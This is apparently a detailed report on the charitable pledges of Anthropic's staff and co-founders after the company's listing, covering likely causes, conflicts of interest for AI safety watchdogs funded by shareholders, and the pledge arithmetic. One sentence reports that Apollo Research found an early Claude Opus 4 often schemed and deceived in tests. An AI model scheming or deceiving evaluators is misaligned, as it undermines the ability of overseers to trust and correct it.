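The sponsor of a donor-advised fund reports each year which charities received its grants, but it does not have to link them to donors, so gifts from Anthropic's staff are listed with everyone else's. A sudden rise in one sponsor's grants to a malaria charity could suggest that Anthropic's staff were supporting it, but would not prove it. Direct gifts are no easier to trace, because American public charities can omit donors' names from the tax returns they publish.

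The reports also come late. A sponsor can file its return for 2027 as late as November 2028, so the first big grants after the lockup may not become public for more than a year.

Political donations are much easier to see because federal campaigns must report the name and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026, used these records to count $401,250 from Anthropic employees to campaigns supporting four candidates. The candidates included Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, who wrote AI safety laws in California and New York.

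These gifts are tiny compared with the $23 billion of stock that employees have reportedly pledged to charity. Public records alone are misleading because they mainly show Anthropic staff's donations to politicians.

### What the co-founders have given and said

#### Dario Amodei's vaccine donation

The best-documented gift by a co-founder is $10,000 that Dario Amodei gave as a graduate student in physics. He explained it in 2010 on the blog of GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. In the post, *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)*, he says he had been giving to health and development work in poor countries since 2006.

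Amodei narrowed his choice to VillageReach, which improved the delivery of children's vaccines, and Stop TB, which paid for tuberculosis treatment through governments. GiveWell estimated that VillageReach prevented an infant's death for about $545 and that Stop TB prevented a death for $150 to $750. Stop TB mainly treated adults, and Amodei thought an adult's death was two or three times as bad as an infant's because adults have deeper experiences and relationships. By his values, Stop TB was therefore two to three times as cost-effective.

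He chose VillageReach anyway, because he could check more of what it did. He assumed that complicated projects go wrong unless someone manages them very carefully. He could ask whether VillageReach's vaccines reached the clinics, stayed cold and got to the children, and the charity had at least a partial answer to each question. Stop TB gave drugs to governments, and he could not see what happened after that.

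He also saw his donation as a vote on how charities should behave. GiveWell's donors already supplied a sizable part of VillageReach's income, so other charities might notice that evidence of results brings in money.

Amodei hoped to save about 20 children. GiveWell later became less sure that VillageReach's pilot project had caused the rise in vaccinations, and it now estimates that its best charities spend several thousand dollars per life saved. At that rate, $10,000 would save two or three people.

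His reasoning in 2010 favors programs whose steps a donor can check, which suits vaccines much better than research on AI risk. But he has since spent much of his career on AI risk and may now judge causes differently. The examples of good philanthropy in his January 2026 essay, the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, still came largely from global health. He has put 4.6 million shares, worth about $557 million on 3 December, into donor-advised funds but has not said which charities will benefit.

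#### The other co-founders

Jared Kaplan was already interested in choosing charities carefully as a doctoral student. Pollard reports that Kaplan and Amodei, who was also a doctoral student, shared a car to an academic event and talked about "thoroughly investigating what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good". Kaplan didn't name a cause when he told the story in 2025.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei have signed the Giving What We Can Pledge, according to Transformer. Signers promise to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Signing shows that someone intends to choose charities for their effectiveness, but it shows little about which charities they will choose, because the pledge allows any cause.

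Clark may also influence the company's own giving. Lake (2026) reports in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* that he became Anthropic's head of public benefit in March 2026 and that Forbes expects him to be one of the first managers of the Public Benefit Fund. Lake also cites a City AM report that Clark planned to sell 3.4 million shares. At the offer price, that would raise about $282 million before tax, which he could donate without waiting for the lockup to end.

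Much less is public about the charitable interests of Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah.

#### Ties to effective altruism

The closest tie is through Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic. He co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He married Daniela Amodei in 2017 and once shared a home with Dario, according to the encyclopedia article *Holden Karnofsky*. Open Philanthropy disclosed both relationships in 2017 when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Dario then worked. It also said Dario was one of its technical advisers.

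The Amodeis have since distanced themselves from the movement. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism and did not identify with the term, which she thought somewhat outdated. Benjamin Mann, another early member of the company, was much more open in a 2019 blog post titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist".

The distance has several possible explanations. Sam Bankman-Fried was one of the movement's best-known donors, and his fraud at FTX badly damaged its reputation. A company that sells to governments and large businesses might well want to avoid the association. The Amodeis may also have changed their minds. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of the movement, told Transformer that the movement has worried for years about "value drift", in which people gradually lose their earlier commitments.

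How founders choose charities probably matters more than whether they accept the label "effective altruist". Someone who dislikes the term can still ask GiveWell where to give, and Dario Amodei's reasoning in 2010 would be familiar to anyone in the movement.

#### A gift to Trump Accounts

The only specific gift announced since the listing is to a cause that effective altruists rarely support. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC that one of Anthropic's founders would make "a large gift to Trump accounts over the next few weeks". EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026) notes that he did not name the donor or the amount.

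Trump Accounts are retirement accounts for American children under 18, invested in funds that track the US stock market. The government puts $1,000 into the account of each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. Other people can add money too. In December 2025, the computer entrepreneur Michael Dell and his wife Susan promised $6.25 billion, enough to give 25 million children $250 each.

A founder would need to give a great deal to make much difference to each child. The United States has about 73 million people under 18, so $1 billion spread evenly would come to about $14 each. An effective altruist would probably object that the same money could do far more for children in much poorer countries. But the gift would spread share ownership more widely, which is consistent with Dario Amodei's concern about concentrated wealth. It might also improve Anthropic's relations with the administration.

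So far this is a politician's account of another person's plans. If the gift goes ahead, at least one founder's giving will extend beyond the movement's usual causes.

### What is known about employees

There is even less evidence about which causes employees support. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, according to Transformer. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But 30 people are under 1% of Anthropic's staff, and three of the registrants were recruiters who may have gone to find candidates.

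Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, has signed the Giving What We Can Pledge. Transformer says dozens or even hundreds of her colleagues have almost certainly signed it too, but this is a guess.

The clearest hint from inside the company comes from Karnofsky, who wrote that many employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review Anthropic's safety work. Such donations would create conflicts of interest. His comment also suggests that he expects employees, whom he knows well, to give a good deal of their money to AI safety.

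Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund provider Daffy, told Pollard that people working in AI "are giving now". He is well placed to know, although he has a business reason to encourage giving. He did not say which causes they support.

Early employees' views matter far more than their share of the staff would suggest. At $95 a share, employees' pledges could bring $76 billion to charity, including the 3-to-1 match, and early employees would direct about $60 billion of it. A survey of all current staff could therefore mislead readers about where the money will go, unless it weighted each answer by the size of the pledge.

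### What outsiders expect

Transformer predicts that many employees will rely on advisers who already share their outlook. Coefficient Giving runs funds for particular causes and invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join them. Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project offer similar services to people interested in AI safety. Donors who use GiveWell or Coefficient's health fund would support work unrelated to AI. Transformer is well informed about this network but also belongs to it, since Coefficient is its main funder.

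One set of quick guesses, which circulated among AI safety donors after the May funding round, put the share of Anthropic wealth that would go to worthwhile AI safety work at 17% for the co-founders and 14% for employees. Both figures come to a little over a fifth of what each group has promised to donate. AI safety as a whole could receive more, because the guesses cover only work that their author considered good.

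The guesses rest on very little data, and at least one looks badly wrong. They were based on employees owning 24% of Anthropic and having pledged 65% of that, which would be almost 16% of the company. TechCrunch's estimate of $23 billion at $95 a share is only about 1.4% of the company. The guessed split between causes could still be right, but nobody outside the company has the data to check that either.

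### The case for each main cause

The usual argument for giving to global health and poverty relief comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that if you can prevent something terrible without sacrificing much, you ought to do it, even if the person you help is far away. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children, and randomized trials have shown that bed nets and preventive medicines save lives. Singer told Pollard that the new AI fortunes are "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Critics such as the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar reply that donors overestimate how well they understand distant countries and pay too little attention to the harm aid can do.

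The case for animal welfare depends mostly on numbers. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, most of them chickens and many raised in cramped conditions, yet few donors focus on them. Campaigns have persuaded hundreds of companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, at a low cost per animal. How good these campaigns look depends on how much a hen can suffer and how much her suffering matters compared with a person's, and thoughtful people disagree greatly about both.

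The argument for AI safety is that even a small reduction in the risk of a catastrophe could be worth a lot. Suppose $100 million of research lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each, and GiveWell's best charities would be the better choice. If the research lowers the chance by ten in a million, the cost falls to $1,250 per life and AI safety becomes the better choice, even before counting future generations.

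Nobody can measure whether the research achieved either of these or made things worse. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) says that effective altruists favor global health and AI safety because of their measurable impact, but only the impact of global health work can be measured. Donors who choose AI safety have to rely on arguments about what might happen and on their trust in the researchers. Anthropic's staff know the subject better than most donors do, but they may also be too confident that it matters more than anything else.

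### How charities are preparing

Coefficient Giving has already changed its plans because it expects other donors to arrive. It distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. Since 2014 it has directed more than $8 billion to causes including global health, animal welfare and AI safety. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, citing "considerably more future funding for this kind of work", as Pollard reports.

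Donors can have reason to give more now when they expect others to give soon. Suppose a charity has $10 million this year and expects $100 million next year. An extra $1 million would raise its budget by 10% this year but by only 1% next year. The charity can also use early money to hire and train the people it will need later. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new diseases at the nonprofit SecureBio, made much the same argument in December 2025 to explain his own donations.

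Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient, says it might grow a lot but should not dominate, because there is plenty of room for other organizations and approaches.

GiveDirectly is making more practical preparations. It sends cash to poor households through their mobile phones, so recipients need a phone to take part. Those without one can buy it from GiveDirectly for about $15, with the price usually taken out of their first payment. This year GiveDirectly raised money to build a supply chain that can provide many more phones. Its president, Nick Allardice, is cautiously optimistic but says he can't predict what will happen.

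Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, is similarly cautious. Its executive director, Cameron Meyer Shorb, has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees and expects "quite a bit" of new money for animal advocacy. He thinks midsize donors will be especially important and says effective altruists have learned not to depend too much on a single funder.

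FTX's charitable arm promised large grants in 2022, and some groups made plans around money that never came because the exchange collapsed. Others had to return grants they had received. Kaufman thinks donations from Anthropic's staff would be safer even if the company's value collapsed, because employees earned their shares legitimately and nobody would have grounds to demand the money back. But a charity that hired people in expectation of gifts would still be in trouble if the gifts never arrived.

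### Whether charities can use so much money well

In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Nan Ransohoff (2026), who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimates that the new donors might want to spend $37 billion a year. She starts with $370 billion of expected giving from OpenAI and Anthropic wealth and assumes that donors spend 10% of it a year. She considers 10% fairly conservative because foundations pay out 5% to 9% a year on average and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%.

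At the same rate, the $76 billion from employees' pledges and the match would provide $7.6 billion a year. The table shows what would happen if employees divided this equally between the three main causes, adding about $2.5 billion to each. They will almost certainly not divide it equally, but the comparison shows which causes have the most room for more funding.

| Cause | Approximate giving now | With $2.5 billion more a year |
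|---|---|---|
| Global health, through GiveWell alone | Up to $1 billion in 2026 | 3.5 times as much |
| Farmed animal welfare | A few hundred million dollars a year | Around 10 times as much |
| AI safety | $1.6 billion in 2026 | 2.5 times as much |

Global health could probably absorb the money most easily, because GiveWell's grants are a small part of what the world spends on it. In 2023, governments and donors spent about $4 billion on fighting malaria, less than half of what the World Health Organization said its strategy needed. Cash transfers can grow even further. With $2.5 billion, GiveDirectly could send $1,000 to each of nearly 2.5 million households, after some running costs.

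Giving out cash on this scale might just push up prices. Dennis Egger and colleagues tested this in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), an experiment in 653 Kenyan villages. GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 households, equal to about 15% of a year's local output in the areas that received it. Prices rose by only about 0.1%, and households that received nothing also spent more. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly, but the study was large and randomized. It doesn't show what would happen if a whole country received that much at once.

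AI safety has a different constraint, which is the number of people available to judge research proposals. Coefficient's technical AI safety team made about $40 million in grants in 2024 and more than $140 million in 2025, while its staff tripled. Julian Hazell, who works there, says the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If he is right, the team had been passing over good projects because it had too few people to assess them. But the team was judging its own grants, and it is rarely clear early on whether research of this kind was worth funding.

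In late 2025, three people on that team assessed the technical grants, which came to roughly $47 million per person for the year. At that rate, granting another $2.5 billion a year would take more than 50 additional grantmakers. Hazell's estimate implies that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work seriously, so the field would have to roughly double its number of experts or make much larger grants with less scrutiny.

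Animal welfare charities would have to adjust the most. Most are small, and few have ever managed a budget ten times their current one. New groups would have to form, and some would fail. Research on wild animal welfare is at a particularly early stage, and money alone can't quickly produce scientists trained in it.

Experience with other sudden gifts is more encouraging. MacKenzie Scott, the former wife of Jeff Bezos, has given away more than $20 billion since 2020, often in sums far larger than the recipients had ever received. The Center for Effective Philanthropy followed many of these charities for three years. Most of their leaders said the money had made them stronger, and few reported the financial crisis that skeptics had predicted. But these were established charities that Scott's advisers had vetted, and their leaders had little reason to criticize a generous donor.

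Donors may find it as hard to give quickly as charities do to grow. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which connects funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and doesn't follow automatically from having the money. David Callahan, founder of the news site Inside Philanthropy, says that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy and have too many options, but he expects Anthropic's donors to keep their promises eventually. The historian Benjamin Soskis thinks the sense of danger and promise around AI should make people newly rich from it feel more urgency to give than earlier donors did, though he finds that few technology executives have "managed to empty the safe".

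Even donors who are ready to give may not know enough about the problem. Kat Rosqueta, who heads a center for philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania, told Transformer that people who have worked hard in one area of technology have had little time to understand the communities they want to help. An employee can let GiveWell or Coefficient decide for her, but if most of her colleagues do the same, a few organizations will decide where billions of dollars go.

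Wenar would prefer the donors to spend the money on improving their own industry, because they understand it and work in it. The donors would then be funding people whose conclusions could affect the value of the donors' remaining shares.

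## AI safety groups funded by Anthropic shareholders

People who made fortunes from Anthropic stock may soon pay for much of the work of testing, criticizing and trying to regulate AI companies, including Anthropic. Many of these donors will still own shares when they give. A donor with $50 million of stock left would lose $5 million if a group they fund published something that lowered the share price by 10%.

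In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, much the same access its own employees have. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. On a narrow reading of that rule, an evaluator could comply and still get most of its budget from Anthropic's employees, co-founders and early investors.

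### How a donor's shares can influence a watchdog

The conflict is most direct when a group or its staff own Anthropic stock. A charity that received 10,000 shares through the match and kept them would have gained about $470,000 between the late November low and the close on 3 December. Anthropic can also own a stake in a group. It invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors in November 2026.

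A group that owns no Anthropic shares can still depend on a few people who do. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an anonymous essay from June 2026, reports that the research lab Redwood Research had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. American charities usually record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that a donor stopped giving. But a lab that depends on a few large grants can't easily risk annoying the people who make them. The essay estimates that Coefficient Giving directs 30% to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research. Transformer reports that Coefficient has conceded that it supplies "a concentrated share" of the money and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

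Donors can shape research without making demands, because a group that wants its grant renewed may choose topics its funder likes, and funders tend to pick groups that already agree with them. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. She has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient may instead think her campaign is a poor use of money, and one refusal isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

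People also move between funders, evaluators and the company. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, joined Anthropic in early 2025 to work on its rules for managing dangerous models, according to Fortune (2025). People who hope to work at Anthropic also have a reason to be gentle with it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that one METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company. METR's checklist covered only whether evaluators worked for the company at the time, so the correct answer was no, though METR did reveal the talks in its own disclosures.

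### The stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved

In 2025 Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune Coefficient distributes, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally, according to a spokesperson cited by Pollard. Pollard adds that the couple have not disclosed which nonprofit received it.

Kevin Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic who writes on social media, claims that the shares went to the couple's Good Ventures Foundation. He says the stake grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later and now makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. The growth is plausible, since Anthropic's valuation rose by about the same factor in that time. If his figure reflects the May price and the nonprofit has kept every share, the stake was worth about $16 billion at the 3 December close.

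Since the transfer, a higher share price no longer makes the couple richer. How much influence they gave up depends on who controls the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's budget depends on Anthropic's share price for as long as it keeps the stock, no matter who controls the nonprofit. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, including $6 billion of Anthropic shares, and gives away 8% of its assets a year. A critical report that cut the share price by 5% would cost the foundation $300 million and reduce its grants by $24 million a year. A watchdog that receives 1% of those grants would lose $240,000 out of $8 million, which is a weak reason to withhold a finding. Fear of losing the whole grant is a much stronger reason, and moving the shares from a donor to a foundation does little to reduce that fear.

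### What three watchdogs disclose

#### METR

METR reviews Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. On its website, METR says it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" also cover grants that an employee recommends from a donor-advised fund. METR has taken no money from AI companies, though the companies let METR use their models for free.

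METR now refuses money from all employees of the leading AI companies, but its rule used to be looser. Elizabeth Barnes, its founder, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from employees of AI companies, as long as they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. In March 2026, METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI company executives and from people it worked with directly on major risk decisions.

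METR names more than a dozen funders, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. Good Ventures is not among them, which weakens Bass's claim that METR depends on that foundation and is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR's predecessor did receive about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

METR still has some indirect links to Anthropic shareholders. It has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose backers include Jaan Tallinn. He led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. METR also gets money from pooled funds, and outsiders can't easily tell who has paid into them.

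METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's test for its staff, who must write down every detail of a possible conflict and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less after reading those details.

#### SaferAI

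SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, rates AI companies on how well they manage risk, and Anthropic consistently comes first. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* names Tallinn as SaferAI's main funder and says that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on how it calculates the ratings. Tallinn's support is public, but the essay found no published conflict-of-interest policy that readers could use to judge the arrangement.

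#### Apollo Research

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people, asks the companies it works for to pay a market price. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it won't accept payment that depends on the results, or extra grants or investments from companies it expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation.

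Apollo openly depends on its customers for income. It has published only part of its policy, and that part covers money from the companies but not gifts from their employees or investors.

Other groups are less strict or have said less about their policies. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gets most of its funding from grants and donations but also takes money from large AI companies such as Google. In March 2026, Transformer found that three AI safety nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, had no published rules on gifts from employees of the leading AI companies.

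### Why critics think the ties are too close

Bak-Coleman mainly objects to the whole network, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and their investors' charities paid for the environmental inspectors. He anticipates the objection that some investors have moved their shares into charities, and replies that the problem is the structure rather than anyone's intentions.

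In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) worries about friendships at least as much as money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. Limits on donations would not solve this problem. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for financial auditors, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

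Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky. He thinks AI companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless something holds the whole industry to account.

The critics disagree about how the money affects safety groups. Elmore thinks it makes them too soft on Anthropic. Bass thinks it pays them to frighten the public, which makes Anthropic seem more powerful and leads to regulation that helps the company. Both could be partly right about different groups, but Bass's theory is hard to square with the fact that some of the most alarmed people want to stop what Anthropic is doing. On the day the company listed, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on having AI build more powerful AI by itself.

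### How well the replies hold up

Defenders of these groups point out that few other donors pay for AI safety work. METR's list of funders shows that a well-known group can find money elsewhere, but most groups don't have METR's reputation. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety organization, who described the field as having "effectively one big funder" after Coefficient declined his request for $1 million. The shortage of donors is a good reason for a small group to accept Anthropic-linked money, but it also means the group would have no other donor to turn to if the current one objected to its work.

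Another reply is that gifts from employees are not gifts from Anthropic, since employees choose the recipients and some may want to fund the company's critics. But the match greatly weakens this distinction. If a watchdog refused money from Anthropic but accepted employees' gifts matched at 3-to-1, three-quarters of that money would still come from the company.

The strongest reply is that these groups do criticize the company. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. For one crucial question, the lowest probability they could choose was "under 50%", which covers everything from impossible to nearly even odds. METR still agreed, based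 on other evidence, that the risk was very low. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not.

However, METR refuses money from Anthropic's employees, so its criticism is weak evidence of how groups that take such money behave. SaferAI is a better test because its main funder was one of Anthropic's early investors. It still lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5, and later to the equivalent of 1.7. In 2025, Apollo, which normally charges the companies it evaluates, advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because of how often the model schemed and deceived in tests. Anthropic published that advice when it released a later version.

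People who have moved between these organizations can also criticize Anthropic harshly. Bak-Coleman cites Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, as an example of the revolving door because its chief executive previously worked at OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy. Guidelight's other co-founder, Steven Adler, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed", though Adler used to work at OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Jacob Coxon is a clearer example because he left Anthropic itself, resigning in September over safety concerns, and spoke at the November protest.

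These examples show that ties to Anthropic don't silence everyone, but they can't show how much criticism is missing, because the public never sees the projects a group dropped or the questions it decided not to ask. A better test, which nobody seems to have done for AI, would compare how groups with and without Anthropic-linked donors assess the same models, much as medical researchers have compared company-funded drug trials with others.

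### Possible remedies

#### Selling donated shares at once

If a watchdog sells donated Anthropic shares as soon as it can, it no longer gains when the share price rises. A small group has little reason to keep the shares anyway, since a single volatile stock is an unreliable way to fund salaries. But selling doesn't make the group less dependent on the donor, who probably still owns Anthropic shares and may be deciding whether to give again.

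Large foundations may find it harder to sell donated shares. By Bass's figures, a foundation that sold Moskovitz and Tuna's stake as soon as it received it would have had $500 million to invest elsewhere, instead of shares that were soon worth $7.7 billion. Nobody could have known the price would rise that much, and it could have collapsed, but the example helps explain why a foundation might prefer to keep the stock.

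#### Disclosing donors

Disclosure takes little effort, and evaluators could do much more of it. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined existing AI evaluation reports and found that most left out important context, such as the evaluators' conflicts of interest. It proposes a standard set of disclosures covering who the evaluators are, what access they had and who reviewed their work.

Bak-Coleman argues that AI evaluators could adopt the competing-interest rules of medicine and other sciences instead of inventing their own. The journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the four years before an author submits a paper. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve groups, asks about current employment but not recent jobs or pending offers. Bak-Coleman says its standard also lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed.

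Donor-advised funds can make grants without naming the donor to the recipient, so a group that wanted to fully disclose its funding would have to refuse large anonymous gifts.

#### Capping any one source

A cap on the share of a group's budget that any one donor can provide limits how much the group can lose by offending that donor. The cap would have to count all Anthropic-linked money together. Otherwise, 40 employees could each supply 2% of the budget, and people with the same financial interest would fund 80% of the group's work.

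Suppose a group has $4 million from other donors. It could accept up to $1 million of Anthropic-linked money under a 20% cap, or almost $4 million under METR's old limit of less than half. A low cap protects independence better but leaves much of the new money unspent until groups find other donors.

#### Pooling gifts

Donors could also pay into a common fund and let independent grantmakers choose the recipients, so that no donor could reward or punish a particular group. This protects recipients only if the donors can't replace the grantmakers or stop paying after a critical report. The grantmakers would also need to have few ties to Anthropic, and such people may be hard to find when only a few dozen people do this work seriously.

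Anthropic favors something similar for evaluations. When it agreed in September to pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, it said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Tech Policy Press warns that an evaluator can come to rely too heavily on regular contracts with one company. A compulsory charge on all the leading AI companies would avoid this, because none of them could withhold its contribution from an evaluator it disliked.

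Even if evaluators had better funding, Anthropic would still control what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. An evaluator with no financial tie to Anthropic would face the same limits unless the law gave it a right to inspect the company and publish its findings.

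## How much is promised, how firmly, and when it can be spent

Anthropic, its employees and its co-founders have together promised about 3 billion shares. Those shares were worth about $249 billion at the offer price of $83 and about $363 billion at the 3 December close of $121.04.

| | The match | The co-founders' pledge | Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | About 800 million | 1.35 billion | 847 million |
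| Value at $83 | $67 billion | $112 billion | $70 billion |
| Value at $121.04 | $97 billion | $163 billion | $102 billion |
| Legal force | A promise under a company plan, final once the employee transfers the shares | None | None specific to the fund, whose shares Anthropic still owns |
| Who chooses recipients | Employees | Each co-founder | Anthropic's board, for now |
| Earliest transfer | Some before the listing, most by 17 May 2027 | Part around 17 May 2027, the rest by 18 November 2027 | No date announced |

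The match column combines about 240 million shares that employees have pledged with about 560 million that Anthropic would add. 每日经济新闻 reported that the price had fallen to $114.44 by the morning of 4 December. That price would lower the values in the third row by about 5%.

### How firm each promise is

The co-founders' pledge is the largest of the three promises. It is also the easiest to abandon, because it is revocable and depends on only seven people. If one of them withdrew, the pledge would shrink by about 193 million shares, four fifths of what all the participating employees have pledged from their own stock.

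The match depends on roughly 2,650 employees, so one person changing their mind usually matters little. But the total can shrink even if everyone keeps their promise, because some people will leave before their pledged stock vests.

The fund depends on a single board. Its shares already exist and no donor has to give anything up, but the directors could hold the shares for decades.

### What TechCrunch counted

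The best-known figure for Anthropic's giving is TechCrunch's estimate of $156 billion, published on the first day of trading. Canelakes explains that the estimate assumes a share price of about $95 and leaves out the co-founders. The fund accounts for $80 billion, employees' pledges for $23 billion and the match for $53 billion.

The same shares were worth about $136 billion at the offer price and $199 billion at the 3 December close. At $95 a share, the co-founders' pledge would have added $128 billion, for a total of $284 billion.

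About half of the $156 billion is stock that Anthropic owns through the fund and may not give away for years. Only the $23 billion would come from employees' own holdings.

Press reports put the $156 billion estimate at about a quarter of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025. This compares a one-off sum with a single year's donations. If donors spent the money evenly over ten years and the share price stayed the same, they would add $15.6 billion a year, or about 2.5% of American giving.

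#### Where the $23 billion comes from

According to Faisal, TechCrunch started from the S-1's reserve of more than 550 million matching shares. At $95 each, about 558 million shares are worth $53 billion.

Calculating the employees' own pledges from the company's match requires knowing the average match ratio. If every pledge were matched 3-to-1, employees would have pledged 186 million shares, worth about $18 billion. At 1-to-1, they would have pledged as much as the company, $53 billion.

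TechCrunch's figures imply a ratio of 53 ÷ 23, or 2.3-to-1. If *x* is the fraction of pledged shares on 3-to-1 terms and the rest are on 1-to-1 terms, then:

3*x* + (1 – *x*) = 2.3

This gives *x* = 0.65, so about two thirds of pledged shares would be matched 3-to-1, and they would account for about 85% of the company's match.

It is unclear whether TechCrunch found this mix in Anthropic's documents or assumed it. An even split between the two sets of terms would give an average ratio of 2-to-1 and raise employees' pledges to about $26.5 billion. The overall estimate would then be about $160 billion, so the uncertainty matters much more for employees' pledges than for the total. The $53 billion figure is more reliable because it depends only on the share reserve and a share price. None of these figures include pledges made after September.

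### Whether 20% of Anthropic is committed

In October, Anthropic estimated that the fund, the match and the co-founders' pledge totaled roughly 20% of its shares. With the S-1, readers can check this estimate against the 16.9 billion fully diluted shares that existed before the listing.

| Promise | Percentage of the company before the listing |
|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | 8.0% |
| Public Benefit Fund | 5.0% |
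| Anthropic's match | 3.3% |
| Employees' pledged shares | 1.4% |
| Total | 17.7% |

The total is a little under 18%. A company might fairly round that to "roughly 20%", but the difference of 2.3 percentage points is nearly 400 million shares.

Several things could explain the gap. Shares that employees and the company had already given away would add perhaps half a percentage point. If Benjamin Mann has made the same promise as the seven co-founders and owns about as much as each of them, his pledge would add 1.1 points. Anthropic may also have counted the first 2% that its board can add to the fund, which would bring the total to 19.7%.

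The percentage also depends on which shares are counted. The same promises come to 16.3% of the 18.4 billion fully diluted shares that exist now, but 22% of the 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the listing.

The co-founders' revocable pledge makes up 45% of the committed stock, whichever count one uses. Without the pledge, the committed stock is less than 10% of the company, and more than half of that is in the fund.

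### What has already reached donor-advised funds

Claims about how much Anthropic stock is already in donor-advised funds range from about $250 million to tens of billions of dollars, partly because some people confuse pledged shares with transferred ones. Employees' pledges are binding only for shares they have already transferred to such funds, but some people outside the company have assumed that the pledged stock has already moved and that the pledges are therefore binding.

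The high figures make sense only as estimates of what employees have pledged, including the match. Nan Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* cites a source that put employees' donor-advised funds at $20 billion to $40 billion when Anthropic was worth $350 billion, which would have been 6% to 11% of the company. The pledges and match in the S-1 come to less than 5%, and most of those shares had not yet been transferred.

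The low figure is out of date at best, because Dario Amodei's 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds would have been worth $271 million at the May price, even before counting any gifts from employees.

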